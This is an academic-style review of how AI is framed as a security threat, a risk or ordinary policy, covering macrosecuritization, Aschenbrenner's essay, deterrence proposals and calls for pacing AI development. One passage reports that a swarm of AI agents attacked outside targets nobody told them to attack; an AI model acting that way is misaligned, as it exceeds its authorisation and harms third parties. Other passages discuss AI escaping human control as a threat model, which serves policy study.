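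Language can also obscure who is responsible for AI. Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, closely read 31 English-language texts by prominent commentators on technology, mostly from the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They classed 13 as enthusiastic about AI, 10 as catastrophist, 5 as critical of both camps and 3 as presenting several views. They found that many of the texts describe AI as developing by itself, with people only able to respond. This makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. For example, if a hiring system rejects a woman because of a sexist bias, the people who wrote its code and the people who chose to use it have power over her. Talk of acceleration also makes public deliberation seem too slow and favours the experts and companies that claim to know what to do. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues conclude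 that such talk is a form of depoliticization because it brings AI into politics while discouraging people from taking part in decisions about it.

A speaker can hide the people responsible without presupposing anything. "AI will take your job" is an assertion, but it names AI where one might expect an employer. Some examples also fit the pattern less well than others. The pause letter, which Garibay-Petersen and colleagues quote as a case of machines escaping control, says that AI laboratories are in an "out-of-control race". The laboratories are plainly the ones racing, though the wording suggests that they can't stop. The sample is small, and the researchers chose it to represent prominent positions, so it shows how influential people were talking but not how common each pattern is. Some of their technical evidence concerns weaknesses of GPT-4, a 2023 model, and much of it no longer applies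 to later systems. The point about responsibility does not depend on that evidence, because people choose to build and use a system however capable it is.

Other critics draw on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a speaker seeking mutual understanding makes three claims that listeners may challenge. The speaker claims that the statement and its presuppositions are true, that it is sincere, and that it is right by the norms that apply. The critics conclude that the argument that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction fails on all three counts. They reject its premise that machines can surpass human intelligence, because they think intelligence belongs to living beings in a social world and can't be explained by matter alone. They doubt the sincerity of executives who profit from the technology, though they accept that some proponents are sincere. They also object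 that the argument rests on Western norms and neglects the people AI already harms, such as low-paid workers in Kenya who classify data.

The first objection is weaker than it looks, because a system could be dangerous for what it can do, whether or not philosophers would call it intelligent or conscious. The doubts about sincerity, like those about the 2023 statement, do not settle whether the danger is real. The third objection is the most relevant to securitization, because it concerns who had a say in deciding what counts as a threat to everyone.

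### A prediction that may fulfil itself

Leicht thinks influential people could bring about AI's move into national security by treating it as inevitable, much as customers who expect a bank to fail may cause the failure by withdrawing their money. Leicht uses "securitisation" to mean any shift of AI, or of decisions about it, from civilian and commercial hands to the national security establishment. This is broader than the Copenhagen School's use of the term, because such a shift can happen without anyone accepting AI as a threat to survival.

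*Superintelligence Strategy* assumes that the security agencies of the major powers will soon take a leading role in AI, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* treats the nationalization of advanced AI as inevitable. Leicht notes that the people who make such predictions often have something to gain. Leading laboratories could use close ties with government to keep out new competitors, defence companies could win contracts, and safety advocates could get a hearing from Republicans who would not regulate a commercial product. Other organizations then adapt their proposals to the policy they expect. These proposals attract money and attention, which makes the policy more likely. Meanwhile the debate moves from whether security agencies should take charge of AI to how they should do it, and anyone who answers the second question has already accepted that they should.

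The predictions and the incentives are easy to document. It is harder to show that the predictions changed what other organizations did, and that governments then went further than they otherwise would have. For example, when Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, officials may have been following a fashion or responding to new dangers. Internal documents in which officials cite the predictions as a reason could help settle this, as could drafts that changed soon after an influential essay appeared.

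The main rival explanation is that more capable AI caused both the predictions and the government action. Leicht's argument would be weaker if governments acted mainly after technical advances or attacks, if they acted just as fast in countries where few people made such predictions, or if officials had settled their plans before the predictions became common.

Leicht's evidence supports the claim that the shift was not inevitable, but it also suggests that the predictions had not yet had much effect on governments. In early 2025 American defence spending on AI was still small, and President Trump had presented Stargate, a private investment of $500 billion in computing for OpenAI, almost entirely in civilian terms. Leicht also saw little sign that China's Communist Party was managing AI laboratories as closely as its military contractors. The US government has since become much more involved,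 but this does not confirm the argument, because advancing technology would be expected to have the same effect. Leicht reasonably warns that such predictions could influence governments, but so far lacks the evidence to show that they have.

Leicht accepts that wanting AI under security control is reasonable, but objects to treating the question as settled. Once an issue is secret, the government can tell outside experts that they don't know the real capabilities, and it can withhold the reasons for its decisions from the public. People should have the chance to argue about these drawbacks before accepting them.

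### Critics have presuppositions too

A presupposition can be true. A doctor who says "Your fever is coming down" presupposes a fever, which a thermometer may confirm. Conversation requires taking most things for granted, and officials who have already argued that there is an AI race can't repeat the argument every time they mention it. Identifying a presupposition shows where to look for evidence, but it is not by itself a reason to reject what the speaker says.

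The critics' own language passes the same tests. "We should not let AI hype distract us from the real harms" takes for granted that people are exaggerating and suggests that future dangers are not real. Bareis and colleagues argue that spending resources on one possible future inevitably takes them from other problems. That is plausible for a fixed research budget, but it would need evidence in the case of regulation, because concern about future AI could also increase the total effort that goes into regulating it.

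Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare manifestos from three camps: people who fear extinction, people who want to accelerate AI, and critical scholars who focus on present harms. They accuse all three of treating the future as fixed. They argue that some critical scholarship encourages "a different fatalism" by suggesting that the harms are too deeply rooted for government to fix. This charge does not fit their own example very well, because they describe the Distributed AI Research Institute, which represents the critical camp, as believing that communities can reshape AI or refuse it. Since they use only one text for each camp, their comparison can show that an assumption occurs in a camp but not that most of its members share it.

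### Challenging a presupposition

Answering "no" to a claim often leaves its presupposition unchallenged. A senator who replies "No, winning the AI race should not be our priority" rejects the priority but not the assumption that there is a race. To challenge that assumption, the senator has to address it explicitly, perhaps by asking "What race? Who is in it, and where does it end?" Such questions count as objections, and Lewis's rule applies only if nobody objects. His examples of objections are "But France has three kings!" and a puzzled question about what the speaker meant by "even George".

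The philosopher Rae Langton calls this kind of objection blocking. In *Directive and Empowering Rules for Free Speech*, Langton (2026) distinguishes between countering harmful speech by contradicting it and by undermining the power that makes it harmful. When the minister invokes an emergency to inspect private laboratories, an opponent who says that the inspections would be ineffective is disputing the policy, while one who asks "What emergency?" is disputing the minister's right to order inspections in this way. If enough people with a say in the matter refuse to accept that there is an emergency, the minister has to argue that there is one or use the ordinary rules.

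Blocking interrupts the discussion, and the person who does it can look pedantic or, when the subject is national security, disloyal. Not everyone can do it. A journalist at a press conference can question a minister directly, but someone who reads a strategy document months later can't stop other readers from accepting its assumptions. Bertrand's point about marginalized speakers also applies, since listeners may ignore an objection from someone they don't regard as a serious participant. And where people risk prison for questioning the government's claims about a threat, their silence is poor evidence that they accept those claims.

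## Protecting the nation or protecting humanity

Officials who agree that advanced AI threatens survival may still want opposite policies, depending on whether they mean the survival of the nation or of humanity. If a rival's AI endangers the nation, the government has a reason to build better AI sooner. But a faster programme at home adds to the danger if AI itself endangers humanity, and the remedy is then for every developer to hold back.

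The two remedies also depend on other countries in different ways. The United States and China can't both find safety in being first, but both can be protected from an AI that escapes human control, and either can lose that protection through the other's mistake. A government can pursue a lead alone, with money, chips and secrecy. Restraint works only if other countries join in, and each of them has a reason to cheat while the rest hold back. A government that fears both dangers may therefore choose to pursue a lead simply because it doesn't need anyone else's agreement.

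### Referent objects larger than a state

In a 2009 article, Buzan and Wæver used "macrosecuritization" for securitization whose referent object is larger than a state, such as a civilization or humanity. The process is otherwise the same, but macrosecuritization can also group smaller conflicts together, as when Cold War governments treated civil wars in Asia, Africa and Latin America as part of a single struggle over communism. The book *Chinese Macrosecuritization* examines how China has aligned itself with worldwide security claims of this kind, including those about the Cold War, nuclear weapons and the climate.

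When AI is framed as a security issue, whether the referent object includes the rival's people matters more than how many people it covers. During the Cold War, each side claimed to defend a whole way of life against the other. A call to protect "the free world" from Chinese AI would work in the same way, because it covers dozens of countries but still treats China as the enemy. By contrast, the thinning of the ozone layer endangered people in every country, so rivals could treat it as a common problem.

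### Sears's ten cases

In his University of Toronto dissertation, the political scientist Nathan Sears asked why states so often fail to act on threats to humanity. He called this macrosecuritization failure. It happens when someone with a reasonable claim to be heard presents an issue as a threat to humanity's survival and proposes extraordinary action to address it, but states don't respond strongly enough to reduce or remove the danger.

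Sears looked at ten attempts and found four that succeeded at least in part: the efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, to ban biological weapons, to repair the ozone layer, and to make governments take account of nuclear winter, the cold and famine that could follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. The other six concerned the international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, a "climate emergency" (a later campaign), biodiversity loss, and AI.

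A memorial page, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, reproduces the abstract in which Sears explains why macrosecuritization succeeds or fails. No world body has the authority to speak and act for humanity's security, so the great powers decide together whether a macrosecuritization succeeds. Their leaders hear competing narratives about whether to protect humanity or the nation. The first makes agreement possible, while the second leads each power to rely on its own strength. Which narrative prevails depends on how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups influence the government, and what leaders believe about the threat. When the national narrative prevails, leaders fear one another more than they fear the common danger.

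The control of atomic energy, one of three cases that Sears studied in depth, fits this pattern well. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union would not stop working on its own bomb while the United States still had atomic weapons. Both governments had heard the argument that the weapon endangered everyone, but each worried more about the other having it.

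### What ten cases can support

Sears's thesis is plausible, but the evidence for it is fragile, partly because he counts an inadequate response as a failed macrosecuritization. This definition combines whether people accept a security claim with whether the resulting policy works, two questions that Vuori separates. In *Nathan Sears*, an appreciation of a colleague, Belfield (2023) asks whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success when the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme ever. The great powers agreed that these weapons were intolerable, but their agreement did not remove the danger.

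Other scholars classify the cases differently. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov 2024) holds that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded so far. If that is right, two of Sears's successes no longer count, and if the biological case is also rejected, only the ozone layer remains. Belfield also suggests a success missing from Sears's list, the international control of anti-ballistic missiles. With so few cases, two or three such changes could alter the pattern.

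Sears's argument also risks being circular. Agreement among the great powers is most of what a successful macrosecuritization consists of, so it can't also explain that success. Sears needs evidence that leaders adopted one narrative before they made their decisions, and that they would have decided differently under the other. His three detailed histories could provide this evidence, but his verdicts on the other seven cases are too short to do so.

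What states would lose through restraint may explain the pattern as well as rivalry does. Rivalry alone can't explain it, because the treaties on nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and the ozone layer all date from the Cold War. Only a few companies made most of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and they could develop substitutes. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, when it already had a large nuclear arsenal and saw little military use for them. Atomic bombs and fossil fuels were much harder to give up. AI has great military and commercial value, so either explanation implies that restraint will be difficult. Advocates should try to change how leaders talk and think if the narrative is the obstacle, but if the obstacle is what states would lose, they should look for ways to reduce that loss and make cheating easier to detect.

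*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article on the history of the nuclear bomb that builds on Sears, gives two more reasons for failure, neither of which requires leaders to think mainly of the nation. The first is timing, according to the author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity, and President Harry Truman was only half persuaded that it did. By the time most people recognized the danger, governments had built their defences around the weapon and could not easily abandon it. The second reason is that nuclear deterrence seems to make major wars rarer but the worst possible war far more destructive. The risk in any one year may be small, so each generation enjoys the benefit and leaves most of the danger to its successors. The author thinks AI companies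 might behave similarly if each step towards more powerful systems paid well and carried only a small chance of disaster.

Sears also reached his verdict on AI before the 2023 extinction statement and most of the political argument about AI that followed. His work gives a reason to watch for the national narrative displacing the one about protecting humanity, but ten dissimilar cases can't show that it always will.

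### Aschenbrenner's American project

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is the best-known statement of the national narrative. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that AI systems will soon automate AI research and quickly produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He calls this a matter of national security, says the United States "must win", and expects a government effort he names "the Project".

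One critic applied Sears's thesis to the essay and counted how often certain terms appear. "National security" appears 31 times and "humanity" 6 times. "Existential" appears 7 times, but only one use clearly refers to a danger that AI poses to humanity, while three describe a race with China. Aschenbrenner says he worries most that, just before AI progress takes off, China or another adversary will steal an AI that can do AI research. The critic concludes that Aschenbrenner is promoting the narrative that Sears says has led to failure before.

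The word counts are a fair guide to the essay's emphasis but not to Aschenbrenner's aims, because someone who believes that an American lead best protects everybody would also write "national security" more often than "humanity". The critic accepts that Aschenbrenner probably sees himself as protecting the whole world. Aschenbrenner's recommendations when protecting the nation conflicts with protecting humanity are a better test, and they give the critic a stronger case. He briefly dismisses pausing AI development as "clearly not the way", then relies on that dismissal to argue for a national effort.

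Aschenbrenner answers that a comfortable lead would give the United States time to slow down and work on safety. The critic doubts that a government would use it that way. A government that sees a lead as essential to survival may never feel far enough ahead to slow down. American scientists continued to build the atomic bomb after the German project had failed, and in the late 1950s American politicians worried about a "missile gap" when the United States was ahead. These examples show that this can happen, though a government that feared the technology as much as it feared its rival might behave differently.

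Another objection starts from Aschenbrenner's own suggestion that superintelligence could overcome even nuclear deterrence. If China's leaders believed that, they would have a reason to attack before the Project finished. The critic adds that they would also have a reason to negotiate, and that agreement might be easier than in 1946 because nobody has superintelligence yet. The critic also thought that superintelligence might need so much public money that governments could delay it by declining to start a national project. That argument is weaker now, because private companies have since made substantial progress without one.

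Readers who replied to the critique mostly argued about the essay's facts and tone. One agreed with much of what Aschenbrenner says about the technology, but disliked his talk of a small circle of people who understand what is coming, and suspected that the essay was meant to make its own prediction come true. The same reader doubted a claim that tiny drones could undermine nuclear deterrence, because their batteries would be too small. Another reply was that such claims are empirical, so anyone who thinks they are false should say why. This is fair, because Sears's thesis can suggest what the national narrative tends to lead to, but whether China is close enough to make a race reasonable depends on its chips, its models and its government's plans.

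### Deterrence as a form of restraint

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes to protect both the nation and humanity through deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Competitiveness is meant to protect the nation, and includes making more AI chips at home so that a crisis over Taiwan can't cut off the supply. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous systems and the chips that run them away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The United States and China could both want this without trusting each other, much as the Cold War superpowers both wanted to limit the number of nuclear states.

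The deterrence part of *Superintelligence Strategy* departs furthest from Aschenbrenner. The paper predicts that if one state made a bid for superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing data centres. They would fear that the project could give its owner power over everyone else if it succeeded, or escape everyone's control if it went wrong. Each great power would expect this sabotage and hold back. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

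This would be restraint without a shared referent object. Leaders would not have to care about humanity, because fear for their own nations would be enough to restrain them. This makes the proposal very attractive to anyone who accepts Sears's account of why appeals to humanity fail. But it relies on each side being able to see what the other is building and to agree on which projects are intolerable. A training run may be harder to detect than a nuclear test, because it can take place in an ordinary-looking data centre, and the last steps might involve better software without any new buildings. The article on the bomb also suggests that deterrence may prevent most crises but make the one that gets through much worse.

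### When national measures protect other people

Some measures that a government takes to protect its own citizens also protect foreigners. For example, a government might require AI companies to train their models to refuse help with making a dangerous virus, and to test whether users can get around the refusals. Even if the government cares only about its own voters, these safeguards also protect people in rival countries, because an outbreak could spread anywhere. They also don't weaken those countries' ability to defend themselves.

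If one company's model refuses to help a would-be attacker, the attacker can try another company's, so safeguards in one country are much less effective if developers elsewhere don't have them. Even a selfish government therefore has a reason to want its rivals to have good safeguards, and perhaps to share its methods with them. Other defences against the same threat don't help foreigners in this way. A vaccine stockpile protects only the people who can get the vaccine, and secret research on defending against engineered viruses may look like a weapons programme to other countries.

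A preemptive attack on a rival's data centres is a harder case. If the danger is that the rival will use its AI to dominate the attacker, the attack protects one nation by harming another, and neighbouring countries may suffer in the war that follows. But if the danger is that the AI will escape everyone's control, the same attack might protect all of humanity, including the people of the country attacked. The attacker might justify the attack in the same words in both cases. Whether the justification holds depends on whether the attacker is right about an unfinished technology, and it would have to judge this alone, from secret intelligence, with an obvious interest in crippling a competitor. Even a correct judgement might not be enough, because the rival could rebuild somewhere harder to reach and would be less willing to negotiate afterwards.

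A national measure is therefore more likely to protect other countries when they face the same threat and the measure does not interfere with their defences. Some measures, such as controls on exporting AI chips, are in between. These controls hold a rival back, but Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks they would also strengthen the American position in any future negotiations over an AI treaty with China. They could do that if the United States was willing to relax them in return for Chinese restraint, but they would give China little reason to sign if the United States intended to keep them whatever China did.

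The two kinds of security also overlap when civilization itself is at risk. Writing about nuclear weapons in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) says that failing to protect humanity would also fatally undermine national security, because a nation can't survive the collapse of civilization. A nationalist who accepts this could support restraint, but could still put keeping the lead first if they think defeat by a rival is much more likely than the end of civilization.

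### Calls for restraint up to late 2026

Some calls for restraint have come from both sides of the rivalry. Since 2023, senior computer scientists from China and Western countries have met in the International Dialogues on AI Safety and issued joint statements. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines for AI systems, including that none should help make weapons of mass destruction, or copy or improve itself without human approval. In Venice that September, they warned of catastrophe for humanity and described AI safety as a global public good. They explicitly treat humanity as the referent object and propose mutual restraint as the remedy. The scientists can't commit their governments, but their agreement weakens the claim that concern for humanity is a purely Western idea.

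AI company employees, including senior executives, signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In the full text, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the signatories warn that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems it produces. They say that "industry, government, and society at large" may need to buy time, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, but do not yet ask anyone to slow down.

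The letter names no enemy, and "society at large" has no national border, so its referent object is closer to humanity than to the United States. But the signatories never say that humanity might not survive. The letter's vague wording probably helped attract signatures, as the brevity of the 2023 extinction statement had. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes, accused the signatories of playing down the danger. He objected that phrases such as "emerging risks" could mean either today's security breaches or the replacement of humanity. In the terms of securitization theory, Soares was complaining that the signatories had stopped short of a full securitizing move.

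Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the letter and then made more detailed proposals. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets that nobody had told them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating standards and limits on pace among companies in democratic countries, and seeking agreement with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that agreement with authoritarian governments could include a speed limit on self-improving AI, which Amodei compared to the SALT treaties that limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles.

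In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) adds that the government could block unsafe models, and that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build the next one. These measures address a threat to everyone, but Amodei also promised that pacing could work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and supported cooperation with China on safety as well as export controls against it. The plan treats both humanity and the democracies as referent objects,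 and it assumes that the democracies are far enough ahead to slow down without losing their lead.

Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wishes that Amodei would say directly whether he would accept a pause if China and every other relevant country joined it. The answer would help show whether Amodei puts protecting the nation or protecting humanity first. A universal pause would remove his objection about authoritarian states but leave his other two, that AI will bring great benefits and that people can build it safely, neither of which is about the nation. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* disputes the objection about authoritarian states, arguing that authoritarian government is an internal characteristic and does not by itself make a country a threat to others. That is right, but it doesn't show that China is harmless, which would depend on what its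 government intends and what powerful AI would let it do.

Opponents used the national frame to argue against mutual restraint. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, told the companies in September to slow down on their own if they were worried. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes him as adding that China was "very unlikely to join a global agreement". If he is right, restraint would probably not be mutual, though rules that make American systems safer would still reduce the danger from American mistakes. The strictest proposals also mix the two referent objects, the nation and humanity. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), a summary of their bill defines superintelligence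 partly as AI that could dominate humans, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

### Who speaks for humanity

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, a response to Sears's earlier work, dispute the idea that humanity is a better referent object than the nation because it leaves nobody out. They argue that nobody can speak for humanity from outside politics. Those who claim to speak for it belong to particular countries and institutions, and they decide what humanity is and what threatens it. Powerful states have often justified wars and interventions by claiming to protect human life, and have sometimes excluded whole peoples from "humanity" as savages. Hobson and Corry fear that measures taken in humanity's name would serve a dominant group's interests and be controlled by a global security elite. They also point out that talk of a single humanity hides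 how unequally people cause and suffer from extreme risks.

Their most alarming example is a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which discusses worldwide surveillance and policing as protection against technologies that would let a few people destroy civilization. Bostrom asked only what survival would require if such technologies appeared, but his argument shows how almost any intrusion can look proportionate when everyone who lives now or might ever live is at stake.

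Sears raised this problem himself in a 2020 conversation that Belfield recalls. He asked "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" and admitted that his own work had obscured differences between people. He thought different communities might fear different threats and want different responses, so treating existential risk as a global priority would require a truly global discussion.

The alternatives to speaking for humanity also concentrate power, which partly answers Hobson and Corry. National securitization hands decisions to one country's security agencies, and doing nothing leaves them with a few companies. Speaking for humanity also does not require a world authority. Under the ozone treaty, governments accepted limits on their own industries and kept their sovereignty. An AI agreement that let each side inspect the other's data centres would restrain the most powerful states first,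 though it might also give them a reason to keep other countries from catching up.

Another part of the answer is to set conditions that any securitization must meet. *When is securitization morally required?* sets out some from Just Securitization Theory, which adapts ideas about just war. Securitization is permissible only if it has a reasonable chance of success, meaning that it looks like the best option for addressing the threat. It becomes obligatory only after plausible, less harmful alternatives have failed. By this standard, worldwide surveillance would be very hard to justify while ordinary regulation of AI companies remained largely untried.

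Somebody still has to decide whether the conditions are met, which raises Hobson and Corry's question again. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" are an example. Mowshowitz cites a count from the day of publication in which 1,095 of them worked at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, about 4% of the staff there. They know more than almost anyone about how fast the technology is moving, and they asked for outside control over their own industry, which a group seizing power would be unlikely to do. But they addressed their request to a single government, which people in most of the world had no part in choosing.

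## Treating AI as a threat, a risk or an ordinary policy matter

Much of what governments have done about AI so far does not resemble an emergency response. Officials test models, set thresholds and collect reports from companies, and they expect to continue for years. The original theory of securitization fits this work poorly because it sorts issues into those that politicians handle under the usual rules and those for which somebody has set the rules aside.

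Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, described a category between threats and ordinary policy matters. A threat, such as an invading army, causes harm directly, while a risk is a set of conditions that makes harm possible, such as a town on low ground behind an old dyke. People defend themselves against a threat, but they govern a risk, here by raising the dyke and moving the hospital uphill. Corry called treating an issue as a risk "riskification", and others call it risk-based securitization. *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance* (Morsut and Engen, 2023) explains that riskification needs neither an existential threat nor an outside enemy, and that long-term planning replaces emergency action.

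Mark Rhinard and colleagues (2024) compared both approaches with ordinary policymaking in a study of climate adaptation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapted that study's scheme for AI. The table gives the adapted version in simpler words.

| | Threat | Risk | Ordinary policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Something is about to destroy what we value | Conditions exist that could lead to serious harm | This is a problem we can measure and adjust |
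| What the speaker asks for | Defence against an outside danger | Better oversight and more resilience | The best balance between this goal and others |
| What it permits | Secrecy and action without the usual limits | Precautions and safety margins | Trade-offs, including putting up with some harm |

If AI models could help someone make a biological weapon, a minister might announce that a hostile group is using a particular model to design a virus. The minister is describing a threat and wants the power to stop the group now. The threat could justify shutting the model down by secret order or searching its users' conversations without a warrant.

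A health official might describe the same danger as a risk. Capable models, cheap synthetic DNA and a growing number of trained biologists make an attack easier, whether or not anybody is planning one. The official asks for tests before each model's release, screening of orders by DNA suppliers, and better disease monitoring. These measures have no natural end because the conditions will last. They also include safety margins, so models would refuse some harmless questions to reduce the chance of answering a dangerous one.

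A legislator who treats the matter as ordinary policy weighs each precaution against its drawbacks. Refusals may slow vaccine researchers, and screening may make DNA more expensive for universities. The legislator might settle for rules that leave some of the danger in place, as legislators do when they set speed limits. All three people could agree on how likely an attack is and still disagree about what a government may do to prevent it.

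### Precaution without an end

These categories overlap in practice. Morsut and Engen cite Covid-19 lockdowns as an example of riskification, because governments explained them openly and people accepted them as precautions. Baele and Thomson use the same lockdowns to illustrate classic securitization, since President Macron described the response to the virus as a war. Both descriptions are defensible, so calling something a risk does not guarantee mild measures.

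Scholars also disagree about whether riskification is a kind of securitization. Corry treats it as something separate, with its own advantages and dangers. Thomas Diez and colleagues put the two on a single scale, with risk as the milder degree. A government that requires safety tests for AI has not securitized it on Corry's view, but on the single scale the government has begun to, and it makes sense to ask how much further it will go.

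The milder form has its own drawback, which Diez and colleagues called "a less extreme but permanent or indefinite state of emergency". *Dutch national climate change adaptation policy through a securitization lens* (Mees and Surian, 2023) describes a possible example. After river floods in 1993 and 1995, the Netherlands gradually built a flood programme with its own law, its own commissioner and a fund of about €1.25 billion a year until 2032. Mees and Surian read 19 policy documents and interviewed seven policymakers and experts. They found that the documents present climate change as a set of manageable risks and never as a threat. They suggest that the Dutch had securitized flooding and then depoliticized it before climate change reached the agenda. A country with so much land below sea level has good reasons for such a programme, but heat and drought have no comparable programme and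 get less attention.

Barquet, Morsut and colleagues (2024), in *Variations of riskification*, found something similar in four Dutch, Swedish and Norwegian cities. The cities handled climate risk differently, but all of them depoliticized it, and the focus on technical management obscured its wider social implications. The equivalent for AI would be a testing programme that carefully measures how much a model helps with viruses, while nobody is responsible for asking whether a company should build such a model.

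### Twenty-five American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for these ways of speaking in the United States. They searched the websites of executive departments for documents that explicitly connected AI with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, and kept documents that didn't fit their expectations. They added statements by scientific organizations and think tanks, Aschenbrenner's essay, and press articles from CNN and *The New York Times*, which they chose as representative outlets. They labelled passages in the resulting 25 texts with 30 codes. They drew most of the codes from securitization theory before reading and added others after a first round. They counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

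"Security" was the most common code, with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" with 1,135, while "threat" had 383. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" 7 times, which fits the idea that people who talk about risk tend to want rules.

The clearest contrast is between President Biden's 2023 executive order and a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that advised the president and Congress. In the order, regulation made up 20.32% of all codings and militarization 1.60%. In the commission's report, which contained 696 references to China, regulation made up 3.34% and militarization 10.67%. Two of the 25 texts treated AI as an ordinary policy matter, including a 2024 speech by Antony Blinken, then secretary of state.

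Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think institutions explain much of this. Defence and security bodies look for adversaries because that is their job, while civilian departments already have regulatory tools and fit new problems to them. They also consider political party as an explanation, since most of the threat-oriented documents came from President Trump's first term and risk language was more common under Biden. They call this inconclusive, partly because a 2020 Trump order on trustworthy AI in government was closer to the risk framing.

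Their reference list gives the commission's interim report of November 2019, but they probably coded the final report of March 2021. NSCAI's *Interim report* (2019) has only 96 pages, and the last 27 are bibliography, so 696 references to China would mean about ten on every page of text. The final report has 756 pages, according to The War Zone's *U.S. ‘Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete’ With China On AI* (2021), so the same number would mean only about one per page. If they did code the final report, the party explanation is weaker, because that report came out nearly six weeks after Biden took office, though the commission had done most of its work under Trump. According to NSCAI, its 15 commissioners also worked on a bipartisan basis and reached consensus on the final report.

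The percentages show what a document emphasizes, and the gap between the order and the report is too large to come from chance differences in coding. They are less useful for judging attitudes. The study's highest militarization figure, 43.7%, is for a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, which informs legislators and does not take sides. A briefing on AI and national security has to discuss the military, just as an executive order requiring agencies to write rules has to discuss regulation. Sorting whole texts also takes judgement. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the 2023 extinction statement as threat-based and the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety as risk-based, although both warn of a danger to humanity's existence and neither proposes emergency powers.

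Counting words reveals even less about policy. Biden's order used mild language, but its reporting rule for AI developers rested on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. No one could have predicted from the order's wording that Trump would revoke it in January 2025. To find out what a government is doing about AI, a researcher needs to examine its budgets, legal powers and enforcement records.

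### Britain's AI Security Institute

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The government said the institute would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It would also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. Kyle spoke of protecting citizens from people who would use AI against the country's institutions and way of life, but he also said the institute's work would not change.

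The language moved towards the threat column of the table because it now included opponents who intend harm. But the institute stayed in the science department, went on testing models, and gained no new legal authority over the companies that make them. The main change was in which problems the institute covered. Although no official had claimed an emergency power, a woman turned down by a biased hiring system lost a possible source of help in government.

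*Contesting the AI-Cybersecurity Nexus* (Muller, 2025), an article for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), describes how AI entered British cybersecurity policy. Machine learning had helped to defend computer networks for years without attracting much notice. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, which some British officials called a "Sputnik moment", policymakers hurried to fit AI into existing cybersecurity policies. The National Cyber Security Centre, for example, published guidelines for building secure AI systems. Muller worries that officials drew much of their understanding of AI from companies such as OpenAI, and that reliance on technical experts and industry leaves less room for public debate.

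This account supports Bourbeau's point that a dramatic statement may come late and confirm what agencies were already doing. It is less convincing on the influence of companies. British officials talked to Silicon Valley firms and adopted ideas similar to theirs, but they might have reached the same ideas by watching the technology. Muller also notes that people in government use "safety" and "security" inconsistently. In Muller's description, "safety" means guarding against misuse and "security" means defending systems from attack, but the renamed institute puts misuse under "security". The institute's name is therefore an unreliable guide to British policy, because officials had not settled what "security" meant.

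### Security motives in European regulation

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the best-known example of governing AI by degrees of risk, but it uses "risk" in an everyday sense. The Act bans a short list of practices, sets safety duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, and leaves most other uses alone. A bad credit score can ruin someone's plans, but it does not threaten a society's survival. Most of the Act is closer to the rules for lifts or toys than to the kind of risk governance Corry described.

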